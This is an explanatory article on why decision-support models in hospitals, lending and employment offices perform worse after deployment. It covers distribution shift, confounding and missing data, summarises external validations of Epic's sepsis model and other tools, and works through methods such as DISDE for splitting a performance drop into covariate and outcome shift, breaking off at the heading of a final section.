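# Why decision-support models perform worse after deployment: distribution shift, missing data and unobserved confounding

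## What is a decision-support model, and what must stay the same for it to work?

A decision-support model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output informs a decision about a person. Hospitals use such models to flag patients at risk, lenders to judge loan applications, and employment offices to direct support to jobseekers. Developers fit these models to historical records of what an institution knew about people, what it decided and what happened to them afterwards.

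Many of these models do worse in use than in testing, sometimes because the population or the process that produces the outcome has changed. In other cases, the pattern of missing data has changed or was misleading from the start, or the records omit variables that affected both past decisions and outcomes. Each of these problems breaks a different assumption, and which assumptions matter depends on what the model estimates.

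A risk model estimates how likely an outcome is for a given person. A treatment-effect model estimates how much an intervention would change that outcome. Doctors who see pneumonia patients might use a risk model to predict who is likely to die, so that they can admit those patients and send the others home. They might also use a treatment-effect model to estimate how much intensive care would raise each patient's chance of survival.

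Employment offices face the same pair of questions. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes how they use a person's employment and benefits history to predict who is likely to become long-term unemployed (in Germany, out of work for 12 months or more), and give priority to those with the highest predicted risk. Whether a training course would help a particular jobseeker is a separate question. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021) estimates such effects for training, job-search and placement programmes.

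### Measuring how good a prediction is

X denotes the recorded inputs, Y the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and f(X) the model's prediction. The source is the population and period whose records trained the model. The target is the population and period in which people use it. A loss measures the model's error on one person, for example as the squared difference between f(X) and Y. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, define the target risk as the average loss of a fixed model over the target population. "Risk" here means average error, not a patient's chance of dying.

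Developers usually measure average loss on source records held out from training. Before deployment, they have no outcomes from the target. Even in the source, they may know outcomes only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as borrowers whose loans a bank approved. This is called the selective labels problem.

Two other measures are also common. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random case (a person who has the outcome) above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, one in ten has the outcome.

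A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is above 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold.

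### Covariate shift and outcome shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of people, and P(Y|X) is how the outcome depends on their recorded inputs. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In outcome shift, P(Y|X) changes, so people with the same recorded inputs now have a different risk. Many authors call this concept shift or conditional shift.

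An invented example shows how differently the two behave. Suppose a model sorts pneumonia patients into two groups and correctly predicts that 5% of the lower-risk group and 20% of the higher-risk group will die. The lower-risk group makes up 80% of patients in the source hospital but only 5% in the target, a specialist unit. The predicted risks are still exactly right in the unit, but average squared loss rises from 0.070 to 0.154 because outcomes are harder to predict at 20% risk than at 5%. AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.52 (counting ties as half) because nearly everyone in the unit has the same score.

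If the mix of patients stays as it was at the source hospital but the death rate in the higher-risk group rises to 30%, the model still outputs 20% for that group and underestimates its deaths by a third. AUROC improves from 0.66 to 0.72 because the two groups' death rates now differ more, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was still working well.

Van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome Y given the inputs X, while AUROC depends on the distribution of X given Y. A perfectly calibrated model therefore stays calibrated under covariate shift, when the distribution of X changes but that of Y given X does not. A model that is wrong about some kinds of people will look worse when those people become more common. In diagnosis, unlike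 prognosis, the disease being predicted often causes the symptoms used as inputs. If only the frequency of the disease changes, and sick people show the same symptoms as before, AUROC holds steady but calibration fails.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two of the many causes of outcome shift: standards of care that differ between centres, and unrecorded factors, such as genomic alterations, that are more common in one centre than another. Changes in measurement can also cause it. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Investigators who noticed only that the inputs looked different might reweight the training records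 to match the new hospital, but this would not help. They would need to recalibrate the measurements instead. Butler and colleagues add that P(X) and P(Y|X) usually change together in healthcare.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Treatment complicates the meaning of "risk". Let T be 1 if a person received the treatment and 0 if not. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Nobody ever observes both. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average difference between them among people with given inputs:

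CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The propensity score, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), is the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded inputs. It describes how decision-makers actually assigned the treatment.

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia records contain three groups of patients, and within each group chance alone determined who received intensive care. The numbers are again invented.

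| Group | Share who received intensive care | Risk of death under past practice | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Benefit (fall in risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 20 points |
| Advanced cancer | 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| Neither | 10% | 9.8% | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

If a model predicts death from these records and ignores treatment, it estimates E[Y|X], the risk under past practice. For asthma patients that is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%, the lowest in the table. Their risk if untreated, E[Y(0)|X], is 24%, well above that of patients with neither condition. Asthma patients also benefit most from treatment, by a wide margin, and cancer patients benefit least. (Since Y is death, a benefit of 20 percentage points is a CATE of −0.20.) Each of the three columns ranks the groups in a different order.

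The asthma row is based on a real case described in *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024). A pneumonia model assigned low risk to patients with asthma because such patients had often received effective intensive care. If doctors had sent these patients home because of their low scores, they would have withdrawn the care that made the scores low.

Predictions of risk under past practice also transfer poorly to new settings. If a second hospital gives intensive care to only 20% of its asthma patients, their risk there is 20%. This is an outcome shift, although neither the disease nor the treatment has changed. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues explain that such a prediction carries over only where similar proportions of each subgroup receive treatment. Their example is QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide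 who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored statins that people began during follow-up, so its estimates are lower than the untreated risk wherever statins work. A successful model can also make its own predictions wrong, because doctors who act on them change the outcomes that others later use to judge or retrain it (performative feedback).

The quantity a model should predict depends on the decision. If the aim is to get the most out of a scarce treatment, the model should predict benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the best rule under a fixed budget treats the people with the largest CATE. They also accept that an agency may have good reason to serve the neediest first, provided that it makes this choice openly. In that case, the model should predict risk if untreated.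 A bank needs to know the chance of default if it approves the loan, E[Y(1)|X]. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* that if this chance is small enough, how the borrower would respond to different terms does not matter.

Using one quantity as a stand-in for another still needs an argument. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) argues that jobseeker profiling lacks one, because agencies use predicted long-term unemployment to allocate programmes and nobody has shown that the prediction is a reliable guide to what a programme would achieve.

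### When records can show who benefits

Because one potential outcome is always missing, estimating a CATE from records requires assumptions. There are three standard ones.

- Consistency: the outcome in the record is the potential outcome under the decision in the record, so Y = Y(1) for treated people and Y = Y(0) for the rest. This becomes doubtful if "training" means a two-day workshop in one office and a six-month course in another. Analysts usually add that one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which can fail when a trained jobseeker takes a vacancy that someone else would have filled.
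- Overlap: people with every combination of inputs had some chance of each decision, so 0 < e(x) < 1. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain nothing about asthma patients who did not.
- No unobserved confounding: among people with the same recorded inputs, the decision was as good as random with respect to the potential outcomes.

Under these assumptions, as Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, set out, the CATE equals a difference that analysts can calculate:

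CATE(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

For the asthma patients in the table this is 4% − 24%, which is correct only because chance determined who got intensive care. Doctors do not normally decide by chance. If they had chosen the patients who looked most breathless, and nobody had recorded how breathless patients looked, the treated group would have been sicker to begin with and intensive care would have looked less useful than it is.

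Breathlessness in that story is a hidden variable because it affects the outcome and is absent from the records. It also influenced the past decision, which makes it an unobserved confounder. An effect modifier is a variable that the size of the effect depends on, such as asthma in the table. The same variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier.

Randomised trials rule out confounding by design, but records of ordinary practice do not. Liu and colleagues describe one factor such records can miss, a judge's or caseworker's impression of someone's demeanour. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can establish that confounders are absent, and a larger sample does not reduce the bias. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, warn that the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. Analysts can partly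 address the problem with sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far a conclusion could move if hidden confounding had a stated maximum strength.

A confounder can also be available in the training data but not when the model is used. Coston and colleagues give the example of a child-abuse hotline that records its calls but whose software cannot process speech while the call worker is deciding.

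### Three ways for data to be missing

Records are rarely complete. A person's missingness pattern is the list of which variables staff recorded for them. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data by what this pattern depends on.

Data are missing completely at random if nothing about the person affects which values are missing. *Recoverability of causal effects under presence of missing data* gives the usual example, a technical error that wipes part of an electronic record.

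Data are missing at random if whether a value is missing depends only on recorded data. The name can mislead, because people with missing values may differ greatly from people without them. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, give the example of blood pressure, which doctors measure more often in older people and in those with cardiovascular disease. The missing values are therefore lower on average. But if the missing and recorded values have the same distribution among people of the same age and disease status, an analyst can use the recorded values to estimate the missing ones.

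Data are missing not at random if the pattern of missing values also depends on values that were not recorded. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index. Doctors can see when a patient is overweight and are more likely to weigh that patient, so the missing values tend to be lower, even among people who are alike in every recorded respect. Analysts cannot tell from the data whether values are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to check.

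A missingness shift occurs when the process that leaves values unrecorded differs between source and target. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) distinguishes a patient's full set of values from the values that are recorded. If a hospital changes which patients it tests, the mix of recorded inputs and the risk associated with those inputs can both change, even if the patients and their illnesses do not. In the records alone, this looks like covariate shift and outcome shift at once.

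### What must hold between training and use

Some of the conditions below concern only the source records and can fail before anyone deploys the model. Others depend on how the source compares with the target. A single omission can break several conditions. For example, if nobody recorded frailty, the estimated benefit of treatment in the source can be biased. If frailty is also more common in the target, patients there can have a higher risk than source patients with identical records.

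| Condition | What needs it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome depends on the recorded inputs in the same way in source and target | Risk predictions | Changed outcome process, including changed treatment habits; a hidden variable that becomes more or less common |
| The mix of inputs is the same | Test scores such as average loss and AUROC (correct predictions survive without it) | Changed population (covariate shift) |
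| The source contains every kind of person found in the target (overlap between populations) | All estimates | Changed population, when it brings in people unlike any in the source |
| No unobserved confounding in the source | Risk if untreated; CATE | A hidden variable that influenced past decisions |
| Overlap and consistency of past decisions | Risk if untreated; CATE | Past rules that left no choice; treatments that differ under one name |
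| The effect of treatment at given inputs is the same in source and target | CATE | A hidden effect modifier that becomes more or less common; a changed treatment |
| The process that leaves values unrecorded is the same | Any model that runs on incomplete records | Missing data: missingness shift |
| Values are missing at random | Standard methods of filling gaps | Missing data: values missing not at random |

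## How much worse do models perform once deployed?

When researchers test a clinical risk model at a hospital whose records were not used to train it, its AUROC usually falls by a few hundredths, though some models lose far more and others lose nothing. Part of a reported drop may arise because developers and outside researchers often count cases differently. These measurements all come from hospitals, so they cannot show how much worse lending models, jobseeker profiling or decision support built on language models perform in use.

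### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in about one in eight of the hospitalisations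 with alerts.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital would normally do. The company added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUROC of 0.63, and a higher threshold would also have missed more cases.

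A better explanation for part of the gap is that Epic and the Michigan team were predicting different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, makes this point in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and adds that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. The model's inputs included antibiotics, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Including these late scores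 improves the AUROC, even though they give the doctor no new information.

The choice of sepsis definition alone can change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and evaluated the same scores under three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure.

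The timing of the scores sometimes mattered too. Using a method from Kamran and colleagues, Dutta's team kept only the scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. The Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower it. Definitions and timing can therefore produce gaps as large as the one at Michigan. But these results come from a later model at other hospitals, so they cannot show how much of the Michigan gap is due to definitions and timing.

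Comparing hospitals within one study avoids much of this problem. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine US hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team. At the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. It was 0.72 at two hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The frequency of sepsis does not fully explain the differences, though, since the model scored 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one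 with a rate of 6.5%.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, part of the drop in performance is a covariate shift like the one in the hypothetical specialist unit.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It drops some of the features that critics had objected to, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

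These results may overstate the new model's performance, because doctors could see its alerts and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have prompted the orders that led the study to count it as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

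### How large is a typical drop?

Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. For each tool with at least two studies, they pooled the results and compared them with the developer's own.

| Epic tool | Studies | Developer's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
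| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic had reported, but the tools for sepsis, mortality and missed appointments did much worse than reported. Results varied so much between sites that the averages are a poor guide to performance at any single hospital.

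Some of the lowest figures come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics by drip at home or in clinics. Two of the three mortality studies covered only cancer patients, whose risks are more alike than those of the general population. In the third, which covered older adults in the community, the tool scored 0.82. But researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, so the true averages could be lower. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested first-generation models.

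*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay et al., 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested a model on data from a new hospital. On the new data, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140.

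These figures probably understate how much hospitals vary, since 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of the same two public US databases. The figures also come from stored records. A model in live use has only the data the hospital's computers can supply at that moment, which can cause a separate drop in performance.

### Changed patients or changed data?

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) devised a way to measure that second kind of drop. Their model estimates each inpatient's daily risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2013 and 2017. The training records came from a research database, which receives data between a day and a week after staff enter them.

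Daily predictions need data sooner than that, so the team built a live feed with a delay of under eight hours. They ran the model on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021, covering 26,864 stays and 188 infections. No clinician saw the scores, so the model could not influence care. The model's AUROC was 0.767 on the live feed, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before.

A year had passed between those figures, so patients and practices may have changed, and the data now came through a different system. Ötles and colleagues call the first change temporal shift and the second infrastructure shift. To separate them, they waited until the research database covered the live period, extracted the same stays from it and ran the model again.

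| Period and data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The total gap in AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

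On this measure, performance did not worsen over time, and the live feed accounts for the whole drop. The Brier score, which is the average squared loss (lower is better), worsened by about 0.023 between the two years but by only 0.003 between the two data sources. Whether a hospital attributes the decline to its patients or its computers therefore depends on the measure it chooses.

The team then looked for the inputs responsible. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live feed and the research database at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. A large difference in an input has little effect if the model gives that input little weight, so the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the values from the research database. Replacing medication history made the most difference, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first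 half of the live period. The live system had to combine old and recent tables to cover the previous 90 days of medication history. It also relied on codes for the type of admission, which staff can revise later. The system failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, and most of the patients whose two scores differed sharply had been in hospital during a long failure.

The split is a useful method, but this example is weak evidence about what causes performance drops in general. With fewer than 200 infections in each year, the 95% interval for the AUROC gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the true gap could be zero. The study also covers only one model at one institution, and the live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

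### Models that held up

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that Duke University Hospital trained on its records from 2014 and 2015, did well in Ohio five years later. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments there. The AUROC had been 0.882 in Duke's first internal test and 0.943 in a test on later Duke patients.

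This was still a test on stored records, and in some ways an easy one. It covered only the first 36 hours after arrival, according to a preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, and sepsis seems to be easier to predict early on. When Dutta and colleagues used Epic's second model to predict sepsis within the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 for patients in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

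In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. They trained the models on records up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them at the same hospital on each later year until 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. The kidney model at the community hospital, for example, scored 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The pandemic did not cause a surge of alerts either, although Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention a hospital elsewhere that shut down its sepsis model after the alert rate more than doubled.

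The same group had earlier found that its models' average AUROC fell from 0.948 on stored records to 0.942 in live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a somewhat larger drop in AUROC, significant but still modest, when a model that predicts death after surgery went into live use. The model's developers had trained it on both outpatients and inpatients but then used it only on inpatients, so some of the decline may have occurred because inpatients' risks were harder to tell apart.

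Stable performance at the hospital that trained a model is a weaker result than good performance at a new hospital, because the staff, software and recording habits stay largely the same. It still shows that models do not necessarily get worse within a few years.

### What an AUROC comparison hides

In the German study, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the AUROC did not change. The researchers checked whether this shift would have made decisions worse by weighing the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones at the thresholds of interest, and found no significant difference.

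The Michigan infection model had a more basic problem with calibration. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, but only 0.6% of patients became infected in the first year, and assigning everyone a 0.6% risk would have given a much better Brier score, about 0.006 instead of 0.163. The researchers calculated the model's score from each patient's highest daily risk, which makes it look worse. Even so, the model's outputs were far too high to read as probabilities, though they were useful for ranking patients.

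AUROC also leaves out the threshold, which determines who gets an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model would require a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The Ohio results show that a model with a high AUROC can still miss most cases. Valan and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that one alert in five would be right. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, would then have caught only 27% of its sepsis cases, while one with an AUROC of 0.919 would have caught 76%.

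Researchers can also exclude patients whose outcomes are hard to predict when they measure a model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its second model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and none of them had a reliable score from the model.

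A model can perform better overall than it does on the patients who matter most. In Dutta's study, two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Some of its apparent performance came from distinguishing patients who would soon go home from those who would stay, which doctors can often do without it.

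Age made a similar difference when Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second model at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it on local data (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 in patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

Tuttle and colleagues also show that a model's measured performance depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. A model that scores patients every 15 minutes may produce hundreds of scores during one stay, which researchers usually reduce to a single number per patient. Tuttle's team took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave the AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one. But a doctor who receives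 an alert does not know whether sepsis is eight hours away. When the team instead checked for each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. They then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct.

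## How can a drop in performance be traced to a kind of shift?

Analysts can split a rise in a model's average loss into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to outcome shift. They need outcomes from the target population, and the size of each part depends on which population they use for the comparison. When Ötles and colleagues traced the drop in their infection model's performance at Michigan, they could run the model on the same hospital stays from two data sources. But analysts comparing two different populations can't observe the same patients in both, so they reweight the records they have.

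### Splitting the change in average loss

Let p(x) be the share of the source population with inputs x, and q(x) the share of the target population. Let Lₚ(x) and L_q(x) be the model's average loss on people with inputs x in the source and in the target. The model's overall average loss is then Σ p(x)Lₚ(x) in the source and Σ q(x)L_q(x) in the target.

To separate the two kinds of shift, analysts calculate a third quantity, Σ q(x)Lₚ(x). This is the loss the model would have if the mix of people changed to the target's but its loss on each kind of person stayed as it was in the source. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives:

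Change in average loss = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] Lₚ(x) + Σ q(x) [L_q(x) − Lₚ(x)]

The sum containing q(x) − p(x) is the covariate term, and the sum containing L_q(x) − Lₚ(x) is the outcome term. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) call this split the standard two-way decomposition.

Suppose 80% of people in the source are young and 20% are old, and the model's error rate is 10% for the young and 30% for the old. In the target, half the people are young and half are old, and the error rate is 10% for the young and 40% for the old.

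| | Share in source | Share in target | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | | | 14% | 25% |

With the target's mix and the source's error rates, the error would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The covariate term is therefore 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, and the outcome term is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05.

Both terms measure the effect on the model's errors, so even a large shift contributes zero if it leaves the errors unchanged. Either term can be negative, so a shift that reduces errors can mask the effect of one that increases them.

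A drop in performance can be split this way if the measure averages a loss over people, as the error rate and the Brier score do. AUROC compares pairs of people, so a drop in AUROC can't be split this way. Most hospital studies report AUROC, so splitting the drops they report would require a different measure.

### DISDE and the shared population

The two-way split requires the source's error rate for every kind of person in the target. If the source contains almost nobody over 80, analysts cannot estimate that rate for people over 80. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by measuring outcome shift only among kinds of people who are reasonably common in both populations. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), uses a hypothetical shared population with this mix:

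s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1. Anyone who is rare in either population is also rare in the shared one. The change in average loss now has three terms:

- Source to shared, Σ [s(x) − p(x)] Lₚ(x): this is large if the target has more of the people whom the model already found difficult in the source.
- Outcome shift, Σ s(x) [L_q(x) − Lₚ(x)]: this is large if the model does worse on people with the same inputs.
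- Shared to target, Σ [q(x) − s(x)] L_q(x): this is large if the model does badly on people who are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

The source-to-shared and shared-to-target terms both measure covariate shift, and Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between them is somewhat arbitrary.

In the young-and-old example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for the young and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for the old. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the shared population is 68.3% young and 31.7% old. Its error would be 0.163 with the source's error rates and 0.195 with the target's. The three terms are therefore about 0.023, 0.032 and 0.055, which again add up to 0.11.

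Real records have too many inputs for anyone to count people of each kind, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a record comes from the source or the target. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, its estimated probability that a person with inputs x comes from the target is q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]. Weighting each source record by this probability turns the source's mix into the shared mix. In the example, an old person in the source gets a weight of 0.71 and a young one 0.38. Each target record gets a weight equal to its probability of coming from the source. The analyst then averages the model's loss over each set of reweighted records. If the two samples differ in size, the weights need an adjustment.

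Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data from 2018, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and applied it to Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. They deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed much of the drop to outcome shift. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

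They also tested the method on covariate shifts. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population, most of the drop fell in the shared-to-target term. Retraining on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, the source-to-shared term was larger. Reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These tests were easy because the researchers had introduced only one cause in each.

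### Why the answer depends on the reference population

For the same data, the two-way split gives an outcome term of 0.05 and DISDE gives 0.032. Changing the outcomes before the mix of people gives a third value. With the source's mix and the target's error rates, the error would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16, so the outcome term would be 0.02.

| Population in which outcome shift is measured | Share who are old | Covariate shift | Outcome shift |
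|---|---|---|---|
| Target (two-way split) | 50% | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Shared (DISDE) | 31.7% | 0.078 | 0.032 |
| Source (outcomes change first) | 20% | 0.090 | 0.020 |

Only old people's error rate changed, rising by 10 percentage points, so the outcome term is 0.10 times their share of the reference population. All three answers are correct, but they describe different hypothetical changes. The target population is the natural reference for a hospital or lender that wants to know how much its own error would fall without the outcome shift, as long as the source contains enough similar people.

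Methods that rule out causes one at a time also give results that depend on the order in which the causes are tested. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes such a method for credit scorecards that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model itself. In the young-and-old example, a lender would attribute 0.06 of the rise to the mix of people if it tested the mix first, but 0.09 if it tested the outcomes first.

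Reweighting cannot make two populations comparable if they barely overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of outcome shift is not well defined in that case, and proposes a replacement. Suppose the source in the example had contained no old people, so that its error was 0.10. DISDE would then attribute the whole increase from 0.10 to 0.25 to covariate shift, whether or not old people's outcomes had changed, because the source would contain no data on them.

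The kind of shift identified also depends on which variables count as inputs. Adding education to the inputs changes much of the difference between West Virginia and Maryland from an outcome shift to a covariate shift.

Cai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in satellite images with DANN, a technique that trains a neural network to represent images so that source and target are hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the performance loss from covariate shift, as intended. But the link between this representation and the correct label became less stable, so the loss from outcome shift grew and the model did no better overall.

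### Attributing a drop to individual variables

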